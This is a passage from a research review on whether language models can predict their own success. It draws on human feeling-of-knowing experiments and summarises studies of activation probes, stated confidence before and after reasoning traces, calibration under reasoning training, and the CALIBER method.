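Reder and Ritter did so with arithmetic in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992). They trained people on multiplication problems that few know by heart, such as 23 × 27. Before each answer, people quickly judged whether they could retrieve it directly or would have to compute it. Practising a problem teaches its answer but also makes its numbers familiar, so Reder and Ritter varied exposure to whole problems and to their parts separately. Exposure to the parts predicted the feeling better than knowledge of the answer did. They concluded that an early feeling of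 knowing does not come only from early retrieval of the answer.

The choice between searching memory for an answer and computing it also depends on factors that don't put that answer in memory. Schunn and colleagues list several from Reder's 1987 work: how often retrieval had succeeded on other problems, advice about which strategy was likely to work, and whether parts of the question had appeared earlier.

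In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe separated the effects of familiarity and retrieval. They studied the slower kind of feeling, about items that people had failed to recall. In two experiments with word pairs, people either read or generated the targets, and they had already seen half of the cues while rating words for pleasantness. Generating the targets improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. Earlier exposure to the cues strengthened the feeling but did not improve recall. But in a third experiment, with general-information questions, presenting either cues or targets after the first attempt at recall strengthened the feeling, so information about the answer may sometimes contribute.

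### When only part of an answer comes to mind

Koriat's *accessibility account* holds that the feeling of knowing comes from what people bring to mind when they try to retrieve an answer, such as its first letter or a related fact. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, contrasts this with the trace-access view, in which a special mechanism detects that the answer is in memory before any attempt to retrieve it. His account has no such mechanism. Koriat (1998), in *Illusions of Knowing*, specifies that the feeling depends on the overall amount of partial information and how easily it comes to mind.

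If the feeling depends on how much comes to mind and how easily, wrong fragments can produce a strong feeling too. The feeling is a good guide only when most of what comes to mind is correct. Wrong worked solutions in the prompt had a similar effect on P(IK).

Reder's account and Koriat's can both be true. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) propose that familiarity acts early, and that accessible information acts later and only if the question seems familiar enough. Someone may immediately say they don't know the answer if a question is full of unknown names. If they recognise the names, they search their memory further, and what comes to mind then changes their feeling of knowing.

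### How far the comparison with language models goes

These experiments show that people can predict their success on a question in at least two ways, by judging how familiar the question seems or by silently trying to answer it. A silent attempt changes the evidence they base the rating on, but not when they give the rating or what it predicts.

The experiments that manipulated cues carry over most directly to models. An experimenter could repeatedly mention a question's people and places in the prompt without adding anything that helps answer it. If the model's predicted chance of answering correctly rose while its solve rate stayed the same, familiarity would be the likely cause. The finding that Wikipedia articles raised P(IK) doesn't show whether familiarity was the cause, because an article makes the question's terms familiar and may also contain the answer.

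Response timing is less informative for language models than for people. A person's reaction time limits how much they can have retrieved before responding. A standard language model uses the same layers for every token, so it need not take longer to write "90%" when it has already found an answer without writing it out.

A delay has no real counterpart in language models either. Judgements of learning concern whether a memory will last, but an ordinary model's weights do not change between a prediction and an answer. The closest equivalent to short-term memory is the text in the prompt. If an article in the prompt raises P(IK), the higher value applies to runs that include the article. Using it to forecast a later conversation without the article would repeat the mistake people make when they rate a word they have just read. Retrieval practice is also missing when the prediction and the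 answer come from separate prompts, because making the prediction changes nothing in the model that could help it answer.

The largest difference is that people in most of these experiments had to recall a single word or fact, whereas reasoning models often work through many steps. Reder and Ritter's multiplication problems come closer, but their participants judged whether they could retrieve the product or would need to compute it. Someone can correctly feel that they don't know 23 × 27 and still work out 621 easily. For a reasoning model, a prediction of correctness has to include the chance that the working will succeed, and the familiarity of the numbers may be a poor guide to that.

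## What a model can predict before it writes any reasoning

A model's stated confidence may not be a prediction, even if the model was told not to solve the question first. Probes offer a stronger guarantee because researchers can apply them to the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, visible or hidden. If a probe separates the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong, those activations contain information about whether the model will succeed. This information could be a sign that the question is easy for everyone, or even an implicit answer.

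### Probes that use only the question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions from TriviaQA, saved its activations at the last token of the prompt, let it answer at temperature zero and marked the answer. They then averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

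w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Here h is the activation vector for a new question and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A question gets a high score if its activations lie on the same side as those of questions the model answered correctly. The score is not a probability, so it can be tested for discrimination but not for calibration.

The researchers tested the trivia probe, without retraining, on five other kinds of question. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier trained on the same right and wrong answers. The classifier's only input was a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

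| Test questions | Probe | Classifier using the text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Short sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
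| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so good results on familiar kinds of question do not require access to the model. The probe did better when the questions changed to sums or cities. The text classifier had probably learned which trivia topics the model was weak on, which did not help with the new questions, while the activations contained information that carried over.

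The direction that predicts success on factual questions did not carry over to the math word problems in GSM8K. Probes trained on each dataset's own questions did reasonably well, so the activations contain some information about success on word problems, but in a different direction. No model answered more than 44% of these problems correctly. One of the models was a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, but the researchers prompted it like the others, with no special provision for reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length.

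Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, which has three reasoning-effort settings, again using only activations from before the model writes anything. On mathematics, the probe was trained to predict whether the most common answer among five runs would be correct.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Probe AUROC | AUROC of a classifier using the question's words |
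|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The linear probe's advance predictions got worse as the model reasoned more. This may be because the outcome then depends more on how the reasoning goes and less on the question. But a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that they still contained much of the information in a form that a linear probe could not extract. The evidence is mixed, because the neural network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the solve rate on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. Failures are also rarer at high effort, so any probe has fewer of them to learn from.

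For code, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on two small Qwen models, but predictions from the question's words alone reached about 0.85. For a small reasoning model derived from R1, predictions from the words were slightly better than the probe's. On these tasks, the probes added little to what the question's wording could already predict.

### The same questions before and after answering

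Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much better an answer's correctness can be predicted after the model has given it than before. The study used nine datasets, three each for facts, logic and mathematics. Seven models stated their confidence before and after answering: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kale also trained probes on the open models' activations at both points. Kale ran all models at temperature zero and scored both estimates in each pair against the same answer.

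| AUROC, before → after | Facts | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, stated | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| Open models, stated (average) | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.59 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Open models, probe (average) | 0.696 → 0.756 | 0.628 → 0.722 | 0.634 → 0.668 |

Most of the gains from answering are small. Kale finds that stated confidence improves most on mathematics and suggests that longer solutions reveal more about whether the answer is right. That pattern comes almost entirely from Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of the other six models, the gain was smaller on mathematics than on facts. Claude's two mathematics figures also match those in Kale's other paper, *Beyond Calibration*, so they are probably not independent confirmation.

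Calibration usually improved after answering too, but calibration figures, unlike AUROC, depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test set. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. A model that is normally right 90% of the time, and gives 90% as its confidence, would look overconfident on such a set.

The probes did better than the models' own statements at both points. Even the probe given only the question separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than the confidence the open models stated after answering. This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of marked answers to the same kind of question and the models were not. Still, it shows that a model's activations can contain much more information about its chances of answering correctly than its statements do, so poor stated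 predictions do not prove that the model lacks this information.

Logic is the exception. Averaged over the two closed models, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better before answering than after. The whole effect comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell from 0.77 to 0.70, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Claude's two scores had standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.05 across three repetitions, so the drop could be due to chance.

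It is also unclear whether Claude's earlier estimate was a prediction. Kale prompted the models not to solve the problem, but also to think briefly about the number of steps and how they might fail. The open models were limited to replies of at most 32 tokens, too few to write out most solutions. For the closed models, Kale set the temperature to zero, left the other settings at the providers' defaults and reported no setting for reasoning. Claude or GPT-5.4 may therefore have worked on some puzzles in a hidden trace before stating any confidence. That could make an early estimate as good as a late one, but it would not explain why the early estimate should be better.

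### Predicting the later estimate

Kale then tried to close the gap between the two probes by training an early predictor to reproduce the later probe's confidence, rather than to predict whether each answer was right. At test time, the predictor needs only the activations from before the answer. Its AUROC was 0.731 on facts, 0.696 on logic and 0.652 on mathematics, in each case between the scores of the early and late probes.

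Kale reports that this recovered 66%, 58.5% and 32% of the gap. Calculating the shares from the average AUROCs gives different figures:

Facts: (0.731 − 0.696) / (0.756 − 0.696) = 58%

Logic: (0.696 − 0.628) / (0.722 − 0.628) = 72%

Mathematics: (0.652 − 0.634) / (0.668 − 0.634) = 53%

Averaging shares calculated separately for each model could explain the difference. Mathematics recovers least on either calculation, but whether facts or logic recovers most depends on which calculation is used.

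It may seem that the predictor has learned to foresee something that only the answer reveals. The mathematics of ideal confidence suggests a simpler explanation. If t is the later confidence and h the early activations, then minimising squared error teaches the predictor the average of t given h. For an ideal later estimator,

E[t | h] = P(correct | h)

This is the same quantity that an early probe learns from right and wrong answers. The later confidence is a better training target because it is less noisy. In the earlier example with a solve rate of 60%, the right-or-wrong outcomes have a variance of 0.24, but the ideal confidence after the trace has a variance of only 0.135. A predictor therefore needs fewer examples to learn their common average from the confidence than from the outcomes.

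If this explanation is right, the early activations already contained the information and the ordinary early probe failed to extract it. The AUROCs of 0.696, 0.628 and 0.634 would then be lower bounds on how well one can predict correctness from the question, and the gain from answering would be smaller than the gap between the two probes' scores. Kale found that the new predictor helped even with 25 training examples, but the later probe used to train it had been trained on the full training set. The method transferred between datasets of the same kind, but not reliably between facts, logic and mathematics.

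### Familiar names

A model's success on a question can be predictable for several reasons, and only some of them involve information the model has about itself. Experiments on human memory suggest familiarity as one possible reason. A model might have a good chance of answering correctly just because the person or place in the question is familiar to it.

Some of the most extreme cases in *No Answer Needed* fit this idea. Among the birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest probe scores. The probe score was also high for the author A. A. Milne, whose birth the model placed ten years too late, and low for the actor Jim Carter, whose birth year it gave correctly. If the probe responds to how well known a person is, it will usually be right, since models tend to be more accurate about famous people, but it will fail when the model recognises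 the name and gives the wrong date.

Recognition may also affect whether a model answers at all. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe earlier work in which Ferrando and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features, to small versions of Google's Gemma model. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the features that best distinguish questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and found "knowledge-awareness" directions that causally affect whether the model refuses to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer, and these replies tended to get low probe scores, below those of ordinary wrong answers. The probe may therefore partly measure the signal that leads a model to decline.

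The trivia probe also predicted success on short sums, so familiar names cannot be the whole explanation. Small numbers may be familiar to a model in the same way as famous people, but the model may also have worked out 5 plus 2 by the end of the question. The probe's score alone does not distinguish these possibilities.

### Hard for everyone, or hard for this model

A model could also make good predictions by recognising which questions are hard in general. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with the AMC problems, whose difficulty for people is known from many students' results. Probes on the models' activations predicted human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect ranking. They predicted the model's own solve rate less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this difference may come from noise in the solve rates, which were estimated from 50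 runs per problem for the smaller models and only five for GPT-OSS-20B.

Problems that are hard for people are not always hard for the model, though. At every level of reasoning effort, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. The model also wrote longer traces for problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. So the activations contain information about which problems are hard for the model as well as which are hard for students. But similar problems may be hard for different language models, and a comparison with people cannot separate difficulty for this model from difficulty for language models in general.

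Moran and Whiting compared their 20 models with each other using the models' yes-or-no answers. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge its own chance of answering a particular question correctly, without attempting it, better than a signal shared by all models would allow.

Moran and Whiting first looked for a shared scale of difficulty. If every model ranks the questions in the same order but some say "yes" more readily than others, their answers will often differ, but the more confident model will always be the one that says "yes". They used a correlation designed for this situation, which treats each answer as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale. On general-knowledge questions, one such scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. It matched the models' actual performance fairly well over all questions, with a correlation of 0.59, but the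 correlation was only 0.23 on questions where models disagreed about both their confidence and the answer. On mathematics, no single scale dominated.

The researchers' main test compares two models at a time to see whether differences in confidence match differences in results. For example, if Claude predicts that it can solve a question and Gemini predicts that it cannot, Claude should do better on that question. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when the differences are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. The averages were 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, these small effects disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. The effect on MATH came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the reasoning model often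 solved the problem before predicting whether it could.

Moran and Whiting tested whether τ was low only because no model's confidence predicted its results well. They shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence answer with its result. Each model's confidence still predicted that model's results exactly as well as before, but it was no longer related to the other models' confidence. The pairwise scores were clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, except on MATH. Most of the information the models' confidence gave about their success was therefore shared between models.

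In another comparison, the researchers asked one model the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of "yes" answers to predict its results. The average answer of all the models predicted those results better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 with the average and 0.62 with the model's own answers. This is weaker evidence than the pairwise test, since averaging over many models removes individual errors and could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge.

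The yes-or-no format is the most serious limitation of this work. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure may both answer "yes", and the pairwise test treats them as equally confident. The test could therefore miss a small amount of private knowledge. It also covers only what models output, and Kale's probes show that models contain a good deal of information that doesn't appear in their output.

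Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to rate their confidence, how much effort a task took, how able they were to do it and several other qualities. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings depend on the model as well as the question. The ratings also helped predict failure after the researchers accounted for difficulty ratings from an outside source. But the models gave most of their ratings after answering. A larger model could also report less effort on every question without knowing which particular questions it finds easier than other models do, which is what the pairwise test measures.

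The cross-model test by Kadavath and colleagues is still the most direct evidence about internal estimates, and it found an average difference of only about six points in each model's favour. A stronger test would train two probes to predict one model's results, one using that model's own activations and the other using a different model's. If the probes were equally accurate, the advantage of probes over question text would come from a better measure of general difficulty. The test would indicate knowledge specific to the first model only if the probe using its own activations were more accurate.

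### Deciding whether to make the attempt

A prediction is useful even when it is less accurate than a later judgement, because it is available before the model does any computation on the answer. A judgement can still be used to decide whether to keep the answer, discard it or try again, but only after that computation is done. In Kale's experiments, getting an estimate after the answer took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as getting one beforehand. The difference should be greater for models that write long traces.

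Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options: two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at each level of effort. For each question, the program picks the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a strong model costs 1 and a weak one costs 0.1. On an easy question that they solve 97% and 92% of the time, the weak model wins by 0.90 to 0.77. On a hard one that they solve 80% and 30% of the time, the strong model wins by 0.60 to 0.28.

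On MATH, this method matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less. On the 2025 AIME, it matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, a small mathematics model was as accurate as the most expensive option at about a seventh of the cost, so the saving came from choosing that model and required little prediction about individual questions.

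These savings do not show that the probes measure anything specific to each model. In the invented example, knowing that one question is easy and the other hard is enough to produce the savings. Knowing a model's particular strengths matters when two models are about equally good but succeed on different questions, and Moran and Whiting found that stated confidence was uninformative in that case.

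Declining a task is a simpler decision because it involves only one model. Barkan and colleagues first asked models how likely they were to succeed on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models appeared to be improving.

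They then offered each model a series of nine contracts, one after another. A correct program earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and the model could decline. If it thinks its chance of success is p, its expected profit from accepting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a model that cares only about average profit should accept when p is above 50%. Half of the tasks were ones the model could solve. Its average profit per offer was therefore half the difference between the share of solvable tasks it accepted and the share of unsolvable tasks it accepted. Perfect choices earn 50 cents per offer, and accepting everything earns nothing.

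The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts even after seeing its own failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious and was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract. Its profit rose, although its confidence became no better at separating solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It could tell them apart to some extent from the start, but a model can only benefit from that ability if it declines some offers.

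For most of the models, the contracts came from tasks that all of them had solved or all of them had failed. A model could therefore have earned nearly the full profit by judging how hard tasks are in general, without knowing its own particular abilities. The losses came from overconfidence and from failing to recognize some hard tasks.

Asking a model to reflect before it decides whether to attempt a task can help. On a set of hard tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline after reflecting on their confidence, the effort required, their ability, or all three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% of the tasks right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it got 32% of the tasks it answered right, and reflecting on all three raised this to 42%. Gemini 3.0 Flash stayed at about 53% in every condition because it chose poorly which tasks to decline, even though its ratings contained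 useful information. However, a reasoning model could start solving the task while it reflects.

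## How confidence changes as the reasoning is written

An ideal estimator becomes more accurate, on average, as it reads more of a reasoning trace. A real model may ignore or misread what it has written. Several researchers have therefore varied how much a model reasons and measured how its stated confidence changes.

### Reasoning for a fixed number of tokens

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. About half asked for facts, and the rest were mathematics problems from GSM8K and the AIME. Each reasoning trace had a fixed token budget. If the model tried to finish early, the researchers added "Wait" to make it continue, and they cut the trace off when the budget ran out. The model then wrote its answer, followed by its confidence.

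A budget of 100 to 500 tokens raised accuracy from 41% to 63% and AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model remained overconfident about its mistakes. Even with no trace, the model gave its answer before its confidence, so the experiment measures how much a trace improves a judgement and doesn't compare judgements with predictions.

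A separate comparison, with a budget of 200 tokens, splits the results by type of question.

| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

The factual questions are a better test of whether reasoning improves the confidence itself. On mathematics, reasoning doubled the share of correct answers, so the two AUROC scores come from very different sets of answers. The answers given with reasoning may be easier to sort into right and wrong, for example because an unfinished calculation is easy to recognise as a failure. On facts, accuracy hardly changed, so most of the improvement in AUROC probably came from the confidence itself. However, some right answers may have become wrong and some wrong ones right, and there were only about 126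 factual questions.

Podolak and Verma propose that a model has no reliable inner sense of its uncertainty and has to discover it by writing out alternatives. They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary. They sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and a split of seven to three gives 0.61. Sampling ten answers used about as many tokens as one 200-token trace. On facts, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89, only slightly above the 0.84 for stated confidence. On mathematics it led by more, 0.86 to 0.73, but there it was rating answers produced without reasoning, only 25% of which were correct.

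These results fit the proposal, but they do not show that the model lacks information about its uncertainty before it reasons. Even without a trace, its confidence on factual questions was better than chance, and Kale's probes extracted more of this information from activations before the answer than the models' stated confidence conveyed. The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that the model's stated uncertainty is more accurate once the alternatives are in the text.

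Podolak and Verma tested how much of the confidence can be recovered from the text alone by giving the traces to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It first listed the candidate answers that appeared in the full trace, then predicted which one the original model would give. Its uncertainty score was the entropy of its predicted probabilities. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for the original model's confidence.

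The trace therefore contains enough information to match the model's own confidence. The two scores may still use different information, and their rank correlation was only 0.57. The prompt also told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence while it reasoned, and in one published trace the model wrote that it was "pretty confident". The reader may have relied partly on such remarks instead of weighing the alternatives.

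### Exploring and revising

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compares six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets of 1,000 questions each. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The ordinary model had a better AUROC in the other three, all on multiple-choice questions. The results printed for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset. This is probably a copying error, so there may be only 30 separate comparisons.

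Higher accuracy does not explain the whole advantage. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart but had a higher AUROC (0.72 compared with 0.64).

The researchers then cut traces on factual questions at every tenth of their length and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. For reasoning models, calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily along the trace. Ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and some became worse calibrated. In one example, the model answered "Cleisthenes" at every cut, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

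To find out which parts of the trace matter, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit traces written by the same R1-trained Qwen model that Podolak and Verma used. The Qwen model then read each edited trace and gave its answer and confidence again. The researchers also tested the Qwen model without its separate passage of reasoning about confidence.

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
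|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without exploring or revising | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the exploring and revising from the trace made calibration about as poor as having no trace, but had a smaller effect on discrimination. Without them, the trace still kept about half of its AUROC gain over no trace on TriviaQA and more than four fifths on NonambigQA. Exploring and revising therefore seem to do more to prevent overconfidence than to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

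The edit also made the evidence one-sided, because GPT-4.1 kept only the parts that directly supported the final answer. Any careful reader would be more confident after seeing only the case for an answer. The result shows that the model's confidence depends on what is in the trace, but it doesn't show that the model needs to explore alternatives itself.

A further experiment avoids this problem by adding exploration instead of deleting it. The researchers gave ordinary models three examples of R1-style reasoning in the prompt. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. The other two models also improved on both factual datasets, so models can show the effect without being trained as reasoning models.

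When the researchers extended traces by adding "Wait" after a model had finished reasoning, calibration did not necessarily improve. This result and Podolak and Verma's, though they seem to conflict, are both compatible with a large benefit from the first few hundred tokens and a smaller or less reliable benefit later. Podolak and Verma found their largest gains when they compared no trace with a short one, not when they extended a trace the model had already completed. They also prompted the model to reassess continually.

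Confidence may also respond to doubt less neatly than the Cleisthenes example suggests. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests this in two small models that accept images as well as text. It compares confidence in the same answer just before an expression of hesitation and at the end of that sentence. In one model, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. In the other, which was trained for better calibration, the figure was 49%. Confidence did not systematically fall in either model. A single sentence of doubt may contain little evidence, so confidence could still respond to longer stretches of exploration.

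### Hard factual questions

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that reasoning training can make calibration worse on factual questions. They compared ordinary models with models trained on reasoning traces and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The table shows results on the AIME and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that these models mostly get wrong. The last column gives the number of questions each model declined to answer in SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual set.

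| Model | Training | AIME ECE | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Ordinary | 0.760 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 1,136 |
| Qwen 14B | Reasoning traces | 0.342 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 102 |
| Qwen 14B | Traces, then reinforcement learning | 0.222 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 103 |
| Qwen 32B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 2,492 |
| Qwen 32B | Reasoning traces | 0.240 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 76 |
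| Qwen 32B | Traces, then reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.570 | 0.515 | 0.695 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.136 | 0.324 | 0.705 | 81 |

On the AIME, much of the improvement in ECE comes from accuracy. The ordinary 32B model got about 10% of the problems right with an ECE of 0.752, which implies an average confidence of roughly 85%. The version trained on traces got 66% right. If its average confidence had still been 85%, its ECE would have been about 0.19, slightly better than its actual 0.240. The fall in ECE alone therefore doesn't show that the model's confidence became more informative, but the rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.81 does.

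On SimpleQA, AUROC hardly changed for any model. The small models trained on traces were worse calibrated than the ordinary ones, while the full-sized R1 was better calibrated. ECE covers only the questions a model attempts, so part of the difference could come from ordinary models declining questions they were unsure of. But Zeng and colleagues also compared the models on factual questions that all versions of the same size attempted. The ordinary 14B model got 12.5% right with an ECE of 0.598, and the version trained on traces got 10.5% right with an ECE of 0.692.

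The same 32B model trained on traces was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on TriviaQA, where it got 73% of the questions right, and worse on SimpleQA, where it got 7% right. A model that rarely gives a confidence below 55% cannot be well calibrated when nearly all its answers are wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that several reasoning models were much worse calibrated on the datasets where they were less accurate. Low accuracy does not explain why reasoning training increased the calibration error on SimpleQA. A model without the right fact may fill its trace with plausible associations that raise its confidence, much as recalling wrong fragments can strengthen a person's feeling of knowing.

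### Training two estimates

In these experiments, the model gives its confidence after an answer. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues train a model to write one confidence before its trace and another after its answer. During training, the model attempts each mathematics problem 32 times. The reward for each run includes points for a correct answer and the right format, plus

1 − (p_before − solve rate)²

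1 − (p_after − c)²

where c is 1 if the run's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. All runs on a question have the same target for the first number, but each run has its own target for the second.

The first number was difficult to train. The training method compares each run's total reward with those of other runs on the same question. If the model writes the same first number in every run, the reward for that number is also the same, so the model gets no signal to improve it. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained only the first number for 400 of the 500 training steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

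The table compares CALIBER with simplified versions of four earlier methods on mathematics problems held out from training. Each of the four produces one confidence estimate. CoCA is the method from *Confidence Before Answering*.

| Method | Confidence given | Training target | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | Before the trace | Solve rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
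| COREA | After the answer | Solve rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| RLCR | After the answer | This answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| DCPO | After the answer | Average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER, second number | After the answer | This answer | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER's advantage was clear for the 7B model but small for the 30B model, where two other methods had a higher AUROC. Models trained with CALIBER were about one to two points less accurate than models trained only to answer correctly. The 30B model trained with CoCA had a low ECE, but its AUROC was close to chance, so its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

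These scores cover only CALIBER's second number, so they do not show whether the model learned to predict its success. The average confidences before and after reasoning are better evidence of that. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test questions | 7B, correct runs | 7B, wrong runs | 30B, correct runs | 30B, wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79% → 84% | 63% → 55% | 94% → 87% | 91% → 65% |
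| GPQA | 53% → 47% | 51% → 41% | 89% → 65% | 89% → 50% |
| TriviaQA | 64% → 81% | 51% → 54% | 90% → 80% | 89% → 53% |
| SimpleQA | 43% → 47% | 37% → 34% | 88% → 53% | 88% → 44% |

Averaged over the three datasets outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by 4.97 points when its answer was correct and fell by 3.61 points when its answer was wrong. On GPQA, however, confidence fell whether the answer was right or wrong, and on TriviaQA it rose in both cases. In every case, the change was more positive for correct answers than for wrong ones.

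On mathematics, the 7B model's confidence before reasoning was already 16 points higher on runs that ended correctly than on those that didn't. The gap grew to 29 points after reasoning, so more than half of it was present before reasoning began. The 30B model's confidence before reasoning differed by only two points between right and wrong runs, and nearly all of its ability to distinguish them appeared after reasoning.

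The 30B model's confidence before reasoning was also badly calibrated. On SimpleQA it averaged 88%, although the model answered only 5% of the questions correctly. On mathematics, weighting the figures by accuracy gives an average confidence of about 93% before reasoning and 83% afterwards, compared with an accuracy of 82%. A drop this predictable means the first figure should have been lower. CALIBER taught the 30B model to judge its answers fairly well after reasoning, but not to predict its success beforehand.

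Finlay and colleagues tested their choice of targets by swapping them, so that the first number's target was whether the individual run was correct and the second number's target was the solve rate.

| Test questions | 7B ECE, CALIBER | 7B ECE, swapped | 30B ECE, CALIBER | 30B ECE, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
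| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
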